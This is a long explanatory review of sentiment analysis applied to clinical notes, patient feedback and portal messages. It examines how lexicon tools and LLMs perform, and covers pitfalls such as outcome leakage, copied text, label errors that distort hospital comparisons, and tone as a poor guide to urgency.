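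The team scored the tools on the 144 notes that both people had labelled the same way. They used macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. Mistral with the patient prompt came first at 0.37, DeepSeek with the patient prompt reached 0.33, and VADER and TextBlob both scored 0.23. A program that always answered "neutral" would score 0.25 on the full sample (an F1 of 0.75 for neutral and zero for the other two labels). The lexicons therefore did no better than this baseline, and the best LLM did only somewhat better. The ranking is also uncertain because the full sample had only seven positive notes, which determine a third of the average. Mistral's confidence interval with the patient prompt, 0.31 to 0.43, overlaps most of its interval with the general prompt.

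Morsy and colleagues then looked at deaths among the 1,162 patients with several admissions, 320 of whom died after leaving hospital. They scored the trend in tone from each patient's first note to the last, with negative values for worsening tone. For the discharge instructions, Mistral's average trend was −0.22 among patients who died within 30 days of discharge and +0.06 among survivors. DeepSeek's labels showed the same pattern, which became statistically significant at 90 days (−0.14 against +0.07). The summaries of the hospital stay showed no comparable pattern.

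The analysis did not adjust for how ill the patients were. Patients close to death get more alarming discharge instructions, so the trend may add nothing to what the diagnosis and drug chart would show. The researchers call the result exploratory and say it should not guide care without larger studies.

### What tone predicts once illness is taken into account

Two earlier studies adjusted for illness, and they provide most of the evidence that tone predicts outcomes. In *Sentiment Measured in Hospital Discharge Notes Is Associated with Readmission and Mortality*, McCoy, Castro and colleagues (2015) used the Pattern lexicon to score the discharge notes of 2,010 psychiatric inpatients and 15,011 general medical patients at a Boston hospital. They scored positive and negative tone separately, because a note can contain a lot of both. They then tracked readmissions in both groups, but deaths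 only among the general medical patients, because too few psychiatric patients died to analyse.

A hazard ratio compares how quickly events happen in two groups. For each standard deviation of extra positive tone, the hazard ratio for readmission was 0.88 in both groups of patients, meaning that the readmission rate was 12 percent lower at any point in the follow-up. The ratio for death was 0.80 in the medical group. These figures allow for age, sex, race, insurance, route of admission and the Charlson index, a standard tally of other illnesses. Negative tone had no detectable effect on any outcome, with ratios of 0.98, 0.98 and 1.02.

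That asymmetry makes the score hard to interpret. If it simply counted symptoms, negative words should have predicted worse outcomes. McCoy and colleagues suggest that negative tone may reflect the sum of symptoms such as pain and anxiety, while positive tone is harder to explain that way and may partly reflect how clinicians felt about a patient. A more mundane explanation is that positive words in a discharge note describe a good recovery, which the Charlson index does not capture because it counts long-term illnesses. The researchers had no information about who wrote each note, so they could not tell whether a positive tone came from the clinician's outlook or the patient's condition.

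Waudby-Smith and colleagues studied a larger group of 27,477 adults in intensive care at another Boston hospital, 11 percent of whom died within 30 days of admission. They ran TextBlob on the nursing notes from each patient's first admission, averaged the scores and adjusted for sex, type of unit and SAPS-II, a severity score based on age, 12 physiological measurements, type of admission and three other illnesses. More positive notes were associated with lower odds of death, with an odds ratio of 0.46 for each 0.1 increase on TextBlob's scale. But the average score was 0.072 for survivors and 0.041 for those who died, and over that smaller gap the same model implies odds of death only about 21 percent lower.

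The more useful test is whether tone improves a prediction. Adding it raised the model's AUROC from 0.8092 to 0.8189. The confidence interval for the improvement, 0.007 to 0.013, excludes zero, but Waudby-Smith and colleagues caution that clinicians may not find the gain meaningful.

Even that gain may overstate the tone score's predictive value. SAPS-II uses measurements from a patient's first day in intensive care, whereas the tone score averaged notes from the whole hospital stay. It therefore included information from days or weeks later, and nobody could have calculated it in time for a useful prediction.

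Later studies have also found this association, but they have not settled how much tone adds to prediction. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sentiment Analysis for Necessary Preview of 30-Day Mortality in Sepsis Patients*, studied 1,844 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More positive notes were associated with lower mortality (hazard ratio 0.58). Their full model had an AUROC of 0.78, but they did not report its performance without the tone scores. They used the same database and software as Waudby-Smith and colleagues, so their study is not independent confirmation. Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Relationship between the sentiment of nursing notes and one-year mortality*, also found that notes were less positive for elderly sepsis patients who died within a year.

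TextBlob also rates how subjective a note's wording is, but the link between this score and deaths differs between studies. Waudby-Smith and colleagues and Sheng and Zheng found that more subjective notes went with more deaths, while Zou and colleagues found that they went with fewer. The patients differed, but a stable measure of clinicians' feelings should not reverse direction so easily.

In *From Sentiment to Signal*, Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026) take the 0.01 gain in AUROC to mean that tone carries real information, but that SAPS-II already captures almost all of it. The correlation between the two was only −0.23, though, so it is just as possible that the tone score is mostly noise with a little information. They also cite Weissman and colleagues' logistic regressions as support, but leave out the small gain in the random forests.

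Clinicians' knowledge does help with prediction when someone asks them directly. Martin-Loeches and Cai cite a 2017 study by Detsky and colleagues in which intensive care doctors predicted whether 303 patients would be alive in six months. The doctors' C statistic, which is equivalent to AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome, was 0.76 overall and 0.90 for the predictions they felt confident about. Martin-Loeches and Cai also cite a 2016 study by Douw and colleagues, in which indicators of nurses' worry raised the AUROC of an early warning score on surgical wards from 0.86 to 0.91. The comparison with the tone studies is rough because the outcomes and patients differ, but it suggests that averaging the adjectives in a note loses most of what its writer knew.

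### Tools built for clinical text

That loss might come mainly from using lexicons made for product reviews or tweets, and several teams have built replacements. The simplest approach is to correct an existing word list. In *Sentiment analysis of medical record notes for lung cancer patients*, Elbers, La and colleagues (2023) asked three doctors and two nurses with long experience in cancer care to rate 200 important words from 1 (unhappy) to 9 (happy). The score for "positive" fell from 7.8 to 5.6, and the score for "negative" rose from 2.4 to 5.8. The 200 words covered about 30 percent of the text in the notes.

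The team then scored more than 3.5 million notes on 10,000 veterans with lung cancer and compared the scores with platelet counts, which tend to be abnormal when these patients are doing badly. The corrected list separated normal from abnormal counts, unlike the original. But on a nine-point scale, the average score was 5.363 for notes written around a normal result, 5.356 for low counts and 5.355 for high ones. With almost 40,000 notes in each group, a difference of less than a hundredth of a point can be statistically significant, but it is far too small to be informative about an individual patient.

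The scores also dipped on day 21 of chemotherapy. Elbers and colleagues attribute this to side effects, which were at their worst and were discussed at a weekly visit. The words that contributed to the dip included "lung", "cancer", "dose" and "chemotherapy", which suggests that the score partly reflected the topic of the visit.

Kennedy, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity and Positivity in the ICU*, started from scratch. Three critical care specialists agreed on 72 positive and 103 negative phrases, including negated ones, and the score is the negative share of the matches:

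score = negative phrases / (negative phrases + positive phrases)

A higher score is therefore worse, whereas a higher score is better in the share formula that general lexicons use. The team also trained a BERT-type model that does not depend on the phrase list. Coverage was far better than with general lexicons, with 88 percent of 198,944 intensive care notes containing at least one of the phrases. To check accuracy, the team compared each tool's scores with people's ratings of 1,493 note fragments, which ranged from very negative to very positive. The correlations were 0.62 to 0.84 for the new tools and 0.28 to 0.46 for Pattern, sentimentr and Stanza, a general language toolkit.

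The large gap is good evidence that clinical vocabulary matters, but the test favoured the new lexicon because every fragment contained at least one of its phrases. A single person produced the training ratings, although three other clinicians rated 100 excerpts and agreed well with one another. Kennedy and colleagues describe the work as exploratory. They deliberately defined sentiment broadly, to cover both the patient and the patient's clinical state, so a high correlation does not show which of the four meanings the tools measure.

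The lexicon did much worse in a later test on whole notes. In *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues (2026) asked five clinicians to read 300 complete intensive care notes and judge whether each note's writer believed the patient was improving, deteriorating or neither, or gave no sign of an opinion. This is much more precise than asking whether a note is positive, because it covers only the writer's view of the patient's course. Fifteen clinicians had signed up but ten dropped out, and the labelling took 15 months.

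The five raters who finished agreed very little, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.19. Nagoor and colleagues therefore tested the software only on notes where at least four of the five gave the same answer (110 notes) or all five did (32 notes). On the doctors' notes with unanimous labels, three models pretrained on medical text and then trained for this task were right 82 percent of the time on average, compared with 35 percent for the lexicon from Kennedy and colleagues. On the nurses' notes, the figures were 71 and 40 percent.

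Medical language models clearly beat a phrase list here, but the 82 percent is based on only the 17 of the 32 notes that doctors wrote, so each note moves the figure by about six percentage points. Including only notes that clinicians agreed on also removes the hard cases. A tool on a real ward would have to score notes like the other 190, where experienced clinicians could not agree on what the writer thought.

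### Notes written after the outcome was expected

The models in that study needed thousands of training examples, far more than the clinicians could label, so the team labeled notes automatically by when they were written. Notes from just after admission or shortly before death counted as negative, and notes from shortly before discharge home counted as positive. Where at least four clinicians agreed that a patient was improving or deteriorating, the automatic label matched their judgment for all 33 notes near discharge and nine of the ten near death, but for only five of the 12 near admission, since many of the newly admitted patients were already getting better.

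Using the calendar is a reasonable way to collect examples of good and bad news, but it is misleading when a researcher uses similar notes to claim that tone predicts an outcome. Suppose a patient enters intensive care on Monday and, after several setbacks, the doctors and the family agree on Thursday to stop the treatment that is keeping him alive. That afternoon a nurse writes that the family is aware of his grim condition and wants comfort measures only. He dies on Saturday. A researcher later averages the tone of all his notes, including those written after the decision, finds it very negative and reports that tone predicted his death.

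The negative notes came after a decision that made death likely, so by Thursday the ward staff could foresee it without software. On Monday, when a warning might have helped, the tone may have been unremarkable. Researchers call this leakage, because the data used to predict the outcome already contain information about it. The effect is especially strong for sentiment tools, since language about dying is some of the most emotional in the record. Waudby-Smith and colleagues print an excerpt almost identical to Thursday's note. TextBlob gave it −0.25, the average of "grim" (−1), "aware" (0.25) and "only" (0).

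Waudby-Smith and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both left out notes from the 12 hours before death. That would not remove Thursday's note, because families and doctors often make such decisions a day or more before the patient dies. Leakage also occurs when notes about transport home and follow-up appointments make cheerful wording seem to predict survival.

Martin-Loeches and Cai set out a stricter procedure. The researcher fixes the moment of prediction (the index time) in advance and uses only notes written before it. The researcher then checks the notes for wording about decisions already made, such as limits on treatment, family meetings or transfer plans. Finally, the researcher repeats the analysis without the last 24 and 48 hours of each stay and publishes both versions. If they differ widely, much of the result may depend on late notes. A real warning is also most likely to appear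 in those hours, so Martin-Loeches and Cai recommend leaving them out only as a check on the main analysis, not as a replacement for it.

*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) follows the first of these steps. Its models learn from questions that take their background from earlier notes and their answers from later records. This keeps future information out of the input, but using notes in chronological order is not enough by itself. A model could learn to recognise notes written two days before a death without learning anything that would help a patient several days earlier.

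### Copied text that makes yesterday's view look like today's

Clinicians often begin a new note by copying the last one and editing it, and the copied words can make a sentiment score understate how much the clinician's view has changed. In this example, the score is the number of positive words divided by all matched words. On Monday a doctor writes a worried note with two positive and eight negative words, which scores 0.20. On Tuesday the patient is much better. The doctor copies Monday's note and adds a line with three positive words, so the new note scores 5/13, or 0.38, although the new line alone would score 1. On Wednesday the patient relapses. The doctor copies everything again and adds a line with three negative words, so the score falls only to 5/16, or 0.31, although the new line alone would score 0.

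Copying on this scale is normal. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, an analysis of 60,127 notes, found that residents (doctors in specialist training) had typed only 16 percent of the text in their notes. Half was copied and 34 percent came from templates. The copied share rose from 42 percent in 2017 to 56 percent later in the study. Senior doctors copied less of their text, 17 percent, but took 57 percent from templates.

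Outpatient notes also contain a lot of redundant text. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* covers more than a million notes at one academic medical centre, where the median share of redundant text rose from 48 percent in 2009 to 59 percent in 2018. Clinicians typed 29 percent of the 2018 text themselves.

The person who signed a note may not have written the copied text in it. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* found that 46 percent of duplicate text came from another author's note. A tone score meant to capture a nurse's worry could therefore include a doctor's wording from the previous week. Nursing care plans and doctors' progress notes, which researchers often choose for sentiment analysis, consisted mostly of duplicate text.

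The usual cleaning steps do not remove all copied text. Morsy and colleagues deleted notes that were identical apart from punctuation and capitalization, which catches exact copies but not a copied note with one new line. Waudby-Smith and colleagues did no cleaning before scoring. Martin-Loeches and Cai propose that researchers measure how similar each note is to the ones before it, report how much of it came from templates, and give heavily copied notes less weight or no score. Researchers would then also need to publish the share of notes without a score, since a tool that gives no score for half the patients on a ward is of limited use.

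Newly written text can also be out of date. A doctor may examine a patient at 9 a.m. and sign the note in the afternoon, so software that analyzes it at 4 p.m. treats a seven-hour-old opinion as current.

A model trained on outcomes might learn to ignore template text by itself, and *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* presents this as an advantage of learning from the full record. This is plausible for text that is the same in every note, but less so for copied opinions, which look exactly like new ones unless the model also sees the earlier notes.

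### Flagging disagreement instead of predicting death

Martin-Loeches and Cai think the field has been predicting the wrong thing, because a doctor on an intensive care round rarely asks for the chance of death within 28 days. They think it is more useful to know whether a patient is worse than four hours ago and whether the team's written view matches the monitors. They propose calculating the risk of deterioration twice, once from the notes and once from the measurements, and alerting staff when the two estimates differ.

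Both risks are probabilities of the same event within the same short period, for example a sustained fall in blood pressure in the next 6 or 12 hours. S_phys(t) is the probability at time t based on measurements such as vital signs, laboratory results and drug doses. S_narr(t) is the probability based on the notes. The disagreement score, which they call narrative–physiology discordance, is

D(t) = logit S_phys(t) − logit S_narr(t)

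where logit p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Suppose the measurements imply a 30 percent risk and the notes 5 percent. The logits are −0.85 and −2.94, so D is about 2.1, and the positive sign means that the measurements look worse than the notes. With the two risks swapped, D is −2.1, which means that staff have written down a concern that the measurements do not show. The logit gives more weight to differences between small risks. A gap between 2 and 10 percent, a fivefold increase, counts as 1.7, while a gap between 50 and 58 percent counts as only 0.3.

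The subtraction makes sense only if both probabilities are well calibrated, since otherwise D may just reflect one model's error. The notes must also add information beyond the measurements. Clinicians copy blood pressures and laboratory values into their text, and if the notes model used those numbers, the subtraction would compare the measurements with themselves. Martin-Loeches and Cai would therefore remove such numbers from the notes model's input and keep phrases that express a judgment, such as a remark that a value is climbing.

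They would also avoid outcomes that staff bring about. If a worried doctor writes a worried note and then starts a drug to raise the blood pressure, a model that predicts the drug from the note has only predicted the doctor's plan.

A high positive score may mean that the patient is deteriorating unnoticed, but it may also mean that the team knows and has not yet written it down, that the note is an old one copied forward, that a sensor is faulty, or that one of the models is wrong. Martin-Loeches and Cai therefore want the system to present the possible explanations and leave the judgment to the clinician. They would raise an alert only when the disagreement is large, clearly different from zero, and either still there after the next note or accompanied by rapid deterioration. They would also keep the number of alerts within a limit the unit has agreed to in advance.

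Nobody has tested the idea. The article contains no patient data. Its research plan has four stages: larger sets of notes labelled by clinicians, proof that the notes model predicts deterioration beyond existing severity scores, expert review of a sample of disagreements, and a silent trial on live wards. Martin-Loeches and Cai list several ways the idea could fail. Clinicians write down what the monitors show, so the remaining disagreement may be small and noisy. Differences in how hospitals write notes may stop a model from working elsewhere. A prompt to look at a patient again may not change the treatment.

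The expert review could be harder than the plan suggests because it depends on clinicians agreeing about why a note and a set of measurements diverge. In the study by Nagoor and colleagues, five clinicians reading the same notes rarely agreed on whether the writer thought the patient was getting better.

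## Patient comments, complaints and hospital comparisons

Patients' comments about their care are less ambiguous than clinical notes, because the writer is usually the person whose opinion the hospital wants. Trained readers also agree about them far more often. When Norman and colleagues had people label comments from Norwegian patients, kappa was between 0.92 and 0.96, compared with 0.19 for the five clinicians who judged intensive care notes. The harder problems arise when software turns thousands of comments into one figure per ward or hospital and managers compare the figures.

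### From a comment box to a manager's screen

By the end of 2019, England's Friends and Family Test had gathered 75 million pieces of feedback and was receiving about 1.3 million more each month. Few hospitals have the staff to read their share. *Enriching the Value of Patient Experience Feedback* (Khanbhai, Symons and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large London trust turned its comments into a dashboard. The team took about 69,000 responses from early 2017, including the answers to "What did we do well?" and "What could we do better?" Software labelled each answer with a sentiment and a theme, such as physical comfort or access to care, from a national framework. Twenty people, including nurses, doctors and data analysts, then helped design the dashboard.

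The designers thought the sentiment of single comments was not useful, because most comments were positive. The dashboard instead shows the average sentiment for each theme, as "doing well" or "to improve" depending on the question. Staff can filter by date and ward, compare similar wards, follow changes over time and open the original comments. They insisted on being able to read the originals, and warned that a negative remark often comes between two positive ones. The staff who tried the dashboard gave it 89.7 out of 100 for usability, but that score does not measure whether it improved care.

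Decisions based on such charts tend to concern buildings and logistics. The 52 studies that Feizollah and colleagues reviewed, 32 of which used sentiment analysis, include only a few examples of such decisions. One hospital identified waiting-room temperature as an easy fix, and an orthopaedic hospital learned that better patient rooms would probably improve patients' experience most. The example closest to clinical care was a system that checked feedback after MRI scans and notified the clinical team of possible problems.

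Ratings alone leave a lot out. *Online Reviews of Health Care Facilities* notes that the standard US survey of hospital patients (HCAHPS) has no questions about compassion, although many online reviews discuss it. Medicare uses the survey's fixed questions, not the comments, in setting hospital payments. Ratings can also be too favorable. In a national hospital survey in Israel, described in *The importance of combining open-ended and closed-ended questions*, patients often gave high scores and then wrote a criticism. They did this more often when rating doctors and nurses than when rating hospital conditions, which suggests they were reluctant to mark staff down.

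In 2013, *Use of Sentiment Analysis for Capturing Patient Experience From Free-Text Comments* argued for filling that gap with software because surveys were infrequent, expensive and limited to set questions, while patients were already describing their care online. Khanbhai, Anyadi and colleagues (2021), in *Applying natural language processing and machine learning techniques to patient experience feedback*, found 19 studies published by the end of 2019, 15 of which used social media or review sites. Feizollah and colleagues found 52 when they searched in February 2024. Many of the newer studies use VADER to score reviews of surgeons or psychiatrists, then compare the scores with the doctor's age or location. Younger doctors tend to score higher, but the scores are weak evidence of clinical skill.

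### Three validations on real comments

*Leveraging AI to Drive Timely Improvements in Patient Experience Feedback* took an algorithm from one London trust and tested it in nine NHS organisations. The algorithm is a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, and treats each comment as an unordered collection of words. At the first five organisations, staff labelled 500 comments by hand, compared their labels with the algorithm's, and added the comments to its training data. The table shows the percentage of comments whose sentiment the algorithm classified correctly.

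| Service | Before local labelling | After |
|---|---|---|
| Community and mental health | 76 | 82 |
| Acute hospital | 87 | 91 |
| Another acute hospital | 87 | 94 |
| Children's services | 72 | 82 |
| General practice and community | 69 | 80 |

The last four organisations, all acute hospitals, needed no further labelling. The study reports accuracy for them only as above 75 percent, its threshold for acceptable performance, which is easy to reach when most comments are positive.

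Three trusts noticed that the algorithm mislabelled comments containing "nothing", "everything" or "OK". The team had merged the answers to "What did we do well?" and "What could we do better?" into one training set, which may explain some of these errors. "Nothing" is a complaint in reply to the first question and praise in reply to the second, so an algorithm cannot tell which is meant without the question.

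The Norwegian study trained its four-label BERT-type model on 2,178 survey comments, about half on general practice and half on inpatient mental health care. Trained on the general-practice comments alone, the model had F1 scores of 93 percent for positive comments, 90 for negative, 84 for neutral and 78 for mixed. A support vector machine trained on the same comments scored 43 percent for neutral and 46 for mixed.

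Norman and colleagues also tested whether the labels could measure patient experience. As they predicted, doctors with better survey scores had more positive comments. Among the 46 doctors with at least ten survey comments, 61 percent of comments were positive for the best-rated third and 22 percent for the worst-rated third. Across 2,985 doctors on a review website, the share of negative comments correlated at −0.89 with the average star rating.

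The ratings and comments came from the same patients on the same forms, so these strong results show that the software can roughly infer patients' ratings from their comments, but not that the lower-rated doctors gave worse care or that the comments add anything to the star ratings.

Norman and colleagues also tested the measure by comparing groups of patients. The odds of a negative rather than a positive comment were 14 times higher among patients who did not usually see their own doctor, and 1.7 times higher among patients with poor mental health than among those who rated theirs as middling. The team had predicted these differences from earlier surveys, so the results support the measure. They also make practices harder to compare, since a practice with many patients with poor mental health may collect more negative comments for the same standard of care.

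The model did worst on neutral comments, a weakness also seen in other health text. It labelled only 69 of the 60,715 online reviews of the doctors in the analysis as neutral. Nobody had labelled the website's reviews beforehand, so the team presumably used the model's own labels to pick the 50 reviews per category for its balanced test. If so, the published scores are consistent with people agreeing with 49 of the 50 "positive" labels, 47 of the "negative", 43 of the "mixed" and only 14 of the "neutral". At least 18 of the reviews labelled neutral were negative. Norman and colleagues attribute the poor result to the rarity of neutral reviews and recommend dropping the label for online data.

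The third validation, *Cost-Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), tested two OpenAI LLMs, the flagship GPT-5 and the cheaper GPT-5-nano, on 512 HCAHPS comments from two American community hospitals. Neither model received labelled examples. Six reviewers, including medical students, recent graduates and practising doctors, labelled each aspect of a comment as positive, negative or neutral. The reference standard was the label chosen by most of three reviewers.

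Both models matched that standard 92 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. Their F1 was about 0.97 for positive labels and 0.90 for negative ones, but no higher than 0.19 for neutral. The overall F1 was still 0.93 because it weights each label by how common it is; a plain average of the three would be at most 0.69. The cheaper model did as well as the flagship and labelled all 512 comments for 4 cents, compared with 18 cents for the flagship.

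### Whether the models beat the people

The American study reports that both models exceeded the baseline of 0.79, the reviewers' average kappa with one another. But that baseline compares one person with another, and both make mistakes. The 0.85 compares a model with the majority label of three people, where the other two usually outvote one person's mistake. Anyone who is right most of the time will agree better with a panel than with a single colleague.

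A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are two equally common labels and each reviewer is right with probability p, with mistakes that are independent of the others' mistakes. The kappa between two reviewers is then

(2p − 1)²

A kappa of 0.79 implies that each reviewer is right about 94.4 percent of the time. The majority of three such reviewers is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has the probability

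M = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This comes to 99.1 percent. A fourth person, exactly as good as the reviewers, would then have a kappa of (2p − 1)(2M − 1), or 0.87, with the panel's label. That is higher than the reviewers' 0.79 despite equal skill, and slightly higher than the models' 0.85.

The 0.87 is only an illustration, because the real comments had three labels and were mostly positive, and because people tend to mislabel the same difficult comments, which shrinks the advantage of a panel. Still, this difference in method alone could produce a gap about as large as the one between 0.79 and 0.85, so that gap is not evidence that the models read better than the reviewers. The results are compatible with the models being about as good as one trained person on clearly positive and negative remarks, which is useful for four cents.

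A fair test scores people and models in the same way. One way is to hold out each reviewer in turn and score both that reviewer and the model against the majority of the others. Another is to compare the model with each person separately, as the study of British asthma and lung posts did, and then compare the average agreement with the agreement between people. Either way, the results should be reported separately for each label, because if two readers rarely agree on which remarks are neutral, a model's poor neutral score may be partly due to the reference labels.

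### What a polite comment can hide

Even a tool that labelled every comment correctly would miss some of what a hospital most needs to know. For example, a patient might write, "Everyone was so kind. On Tuesday I was given the tablets for the lady in the next bed, but the nurse was lovely about it. Thank you all." A careful human reader would label this comment positive, and the dashboard would count it as praise for the nurses, but it also reports a medication error that could have been fatal.

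Averaging makes such comments even harder to notice. Suppose a theme has 40 comments, of which 36 are positive and four describe patients getting the wrong medicine. If the software scores each positive comment 1 and each negative one −1, the average is 0.8, and the ward appears to be doing well. A complaint about the wrong medicine lowers the average only as much as one about a cold lunch, because the score doesn't measure severity.

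Putting mixed comments on a single scale loses information in a similar way. Norman and colleagues also tried scoring positive comments as 1, mixed as 0 and negative as −1. A practice where half the patients are delighted and half are angry then gets the same average as one where every patient has a small complaint and a small compliment, although the two practices need different responses.

Aspect-based analysis recovers part of the detail that a single sentiment label hides. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying healthcare needs with patient experience reviews using ChatGPT*, collected 504,198 reviews from a large Chinese medical website. They gave GPT-4o a template and step-by-step instructions for labelling three aspects of each review separately: the patient's experience, the physician's skill and efficiency, and the hospital's facilities and administration. One review in their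 article was positive for experience and negative for the other two, so a single positive label would have hidden two complaints. On 2,000 reviews that the researchers had labelled themselves, the weighted F1 was 0.91, compared with 0.84 when they gave GPT-4o the task without the template and steps.

The English trusts handled long comments more simply, by cutting them into pieces of at most 75 characters by default and giving each piece its own theme and sentiment. A trust can also set the software to cut at a word such as "however". *What Single-Topic Summaries Miss* (Hsueh, Hsu and Chiu, 2026) raises the same objection to topic models, which sort documents by the words that occur together and assign a review with several subjects to only one topic.

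Neither remedy solves the problem of the comment about the tablets. Even after the software separates it from the compliments, "I was given the tablets for the lady in the next bed" states a fact without emotional words, so a tool could reasonably call it neutral, the label that these tools handle worst. A category such as "physician skill and efficiency" helps little, because it groups a dangerous prescription with a slow appointment.

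Safety needs a separate check, and software can check every comment, whatever its sentiment, for descriptions of something that harmed a patient or could have. Patient Safety Learning's *Analysing hospital responses to patient-reported safety incidents online using large language models* (2026) summarises a study of what happens after patients report incidents online. An LLM could reliably code whether a hospital's reply engaged with the patient, but the results were inconclusive on whether it could tell if the organisation had learned anything. A hospital can estimate how often its comments labelled positive describe safety incidents by having staff read a random sample of them and count the incidents.

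### How a hospital with more complaints can look better

Managers often care less about any one comment than about the share of negative comments, which they compare between wards or hospitals. It is tempting to assume that errors cancel out in a large enough group. They usually do not. The share of comments that a tool labels negative is

observed share = (true share × sensitivity) + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

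The comments a tool labels negative include both the negative comments it catches and other comments it wrongly calls negative. Suppose Hospitals A and B use the same tool. Patients at Hospital B tend to complain indirectly, or in words that were rare in the training data, so the tool misses more of their complaints than it does at Hospital A.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly negative comments | 10% | 12% |
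| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Negative comments caught, as a share of all comments | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| Other comments called negative, as a share of all comments | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Negative share on the chart | 13.5% | 12.8% |

Hospital B has more unhappy patients but looks better than Hospital A. Both figures are too high because there are many satisfied patients, and the 5 percent of them that the tool wrongly counts as unhappy outnumber the complaints it misses. Collecting more comments would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

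The example is invented, but differences of this kind are plausible. In the English test, the algorithm's accuracy before local labelling was 87 percent in two acute hospitals and 69 percent in a general practice and community service. The share of comments that enter the charts can also vary. The algorithm put 22 percent of one organisation's comments in "unclassified", a category meant for text with too many typing errors to understand, and 1 percent of another's.

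There is a standard correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It solves the equation for the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 0.085 / 0.85, or 10 percent, for Hospital A and 0.078 / 0.65, or 12 percent, for Hospital B, which puts the hospitals back in the right order.

The correction works only with the right error rates for each hospital. If an analyst used Hospital A's sensitivity for both, Hospital B's corrected share would be 0.078 / 0.85, or 9.2 percent, and the ranking would still be wrong but would look more reliable because it had been adjusted. Accuracy can't replace these error rates, because the same accuracy can produce different results. A tool that is 92 percent accurate on Hospital B's comments could have a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95,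 and the chart would show 12.8 percent. It could also have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of about 0.92, and the chart would show 17.6 percent. The English study reports only accuracy, so nobody could use its published figures to correct a comparison between trusts.

Estimating the error rates requires labelled comments, and the estimates are imprecise. If Hospital B's staff label 500 comments, about 60 would be negative, and a sensitivity estimate of 0.70 from those 60 could plausibly reflect a true value anywhere from 0.58 to 0.82. If the tool then scores another 1,000 comments, the corrected share of 12 percent has a 95 percent interval of roughly 7 to 17 percent, including the uncertainty in all three inputs. The difference between the two hospitals is well within that uncertainty.

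Counting the negative comments among the 500 that people had already read would give an interval of about 9 to 15 percent. For one hospital in one period, the hand-labelled sample is therefore better than the corrected software. The correction is more worthwhile when a hospital can reuse the same error rates, for instance to follow a monthly trend, but this works only if the rates stay the same, and they may not. *Leveraging AI to Drive Timely Improvements in Patient Experience Feedback* warns that a change in patients or an event like the Covid-19 pandemic could introduce words the algorithm does not know, and recommends regular checks and updates.

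The formula can also give a negative share, for example when a ward's observed share is 4 percent and the specificity is 0.95. This happens when patients are very satisfied and nearly every flagged comment is a false alarm. With more than two labels, the analyst needs the rate at which the tool confuses each label with every other, and rare labels such as neutral have too few examples to estimate those rates well.

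Comparisons are difficult even when nobody has to interpret any text. *Regional variations in inpatient satisfaction* ranked groups of Saudi hospitals by the share of patients who gave the highest overall rating, after adjusting for differences between them. The groups ranked seventh to twelfth had between 2,533 and 8,423 answers each, but none was distinguishable from the national average, so a manager could have learned nothing from their order. Shares of negative comments have the same random variation and are also affected by the tool's errors. They usually come from far fewer texts too. The doctors in the Norwegian survey, for example, had about 25 comments each.

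Correcting for labelling errors cannot fix a skewed group of writers. Only about 20 percent of the Norwegian survey's respondents left a comment, and Norman and colleagues say the comments do not represent patients in general. The skew is better known for online feedback. According to *Online patient feedback*, a research review, people who post about their care tend to be younger and more educated than the population, although their feedback broadly matches some other measures of quality. If one hospital gathers comments by text message and another on paper at discharge, different patients will answer, and the hospitals' shares of negative comments may differ even if the software classifies every comment correctly.

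## Patients' messages to their clinicians

A mislabelled portal message can leave a patient waiting for an answer, while a mislabelled comment only slightly shifts a ward's average. Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that the number of messages patients wrote rose 153 percent between 2020 and 2025. Office visits rose too, so messaging does not seem to be replacing them.

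### From the portal to the reply

Portal messages usually arrive in a shared queue, where assistants or coordinators answer the simple ones and pass on the rest. This sorting often works poorly. One doctor interviewed for *Qualitative Verification of Machine Learning-Based Burnout Predictors in Primary Care Physicians* complained that assistants don't always have the training for it, so most messages end up with the doctor anyway. The doctor's inbox also holds test results, notes from colleagues and automatic notices. In San Diego, only 43 percent of the messages that Baxter and colleagues scored came from patients. In some clinics, an LLM has already drafted a reply when the doctor opens a patient's message, and the doctor edits and sends it.

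Software can label a message and route it by that label before anyone reads it. Fierce Healthcare's *Kaiser Permanente uses AI to redirect 'simple' patient messages from physician inboxes* describes a system that keeps questions about pharmacy hours or refills away from doctors. Its developers wrote that it still needed to improve on messages that fit several labels or none. This matters for safety because a refill request may also mention a fainting spell.

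A label can also change the order of messages within an inbox. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) note in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* that physicians tend to read messages in the order they appear, and they cite a count of 229 messages per clinician per week. Finally, software can score the drafted reply. The routing systems described here use labels for topic or urgency. Sentiment is a tempting substitute for urgency because lexicon tools take little computing power.

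### Why tone is a poor guide to urgency

The table sorts five messages by how they sound and how soon a clinician should see them. The top-left message paraphrases a real one that Baxter and colleagues published, and the other four are invented.

| | Needs a clinician soon | Can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Angry or upset | A patient swears about years of pain, and adds that they wheeze and struggle to breathe all the time | "This is the THIRD bill for the same blood test. Disgraceful." |
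| Calm or cheerful | "No rush, but since yesterday I get some pressure in my chest on the stairs." | "Could you tell me when the pharmacy opens on Saturday?" |
| | "Feeling great! I stopped the blood thinner two weeks ago and have so much more energy." | |

New chest pressure on exertion can be a warning of a heart attack, and stopping a blood thinner can lead to a stroke. An inbox that puts the most negative messages first would place an angry message about a bill above calmer messages about either problem. A more accurate sentiment tool would not help, because the billing message is angrier. Tone depends on how the writer feels or wants to sound, so it is a poor guide to urgency, which depends on the symptoms and the patient's history.

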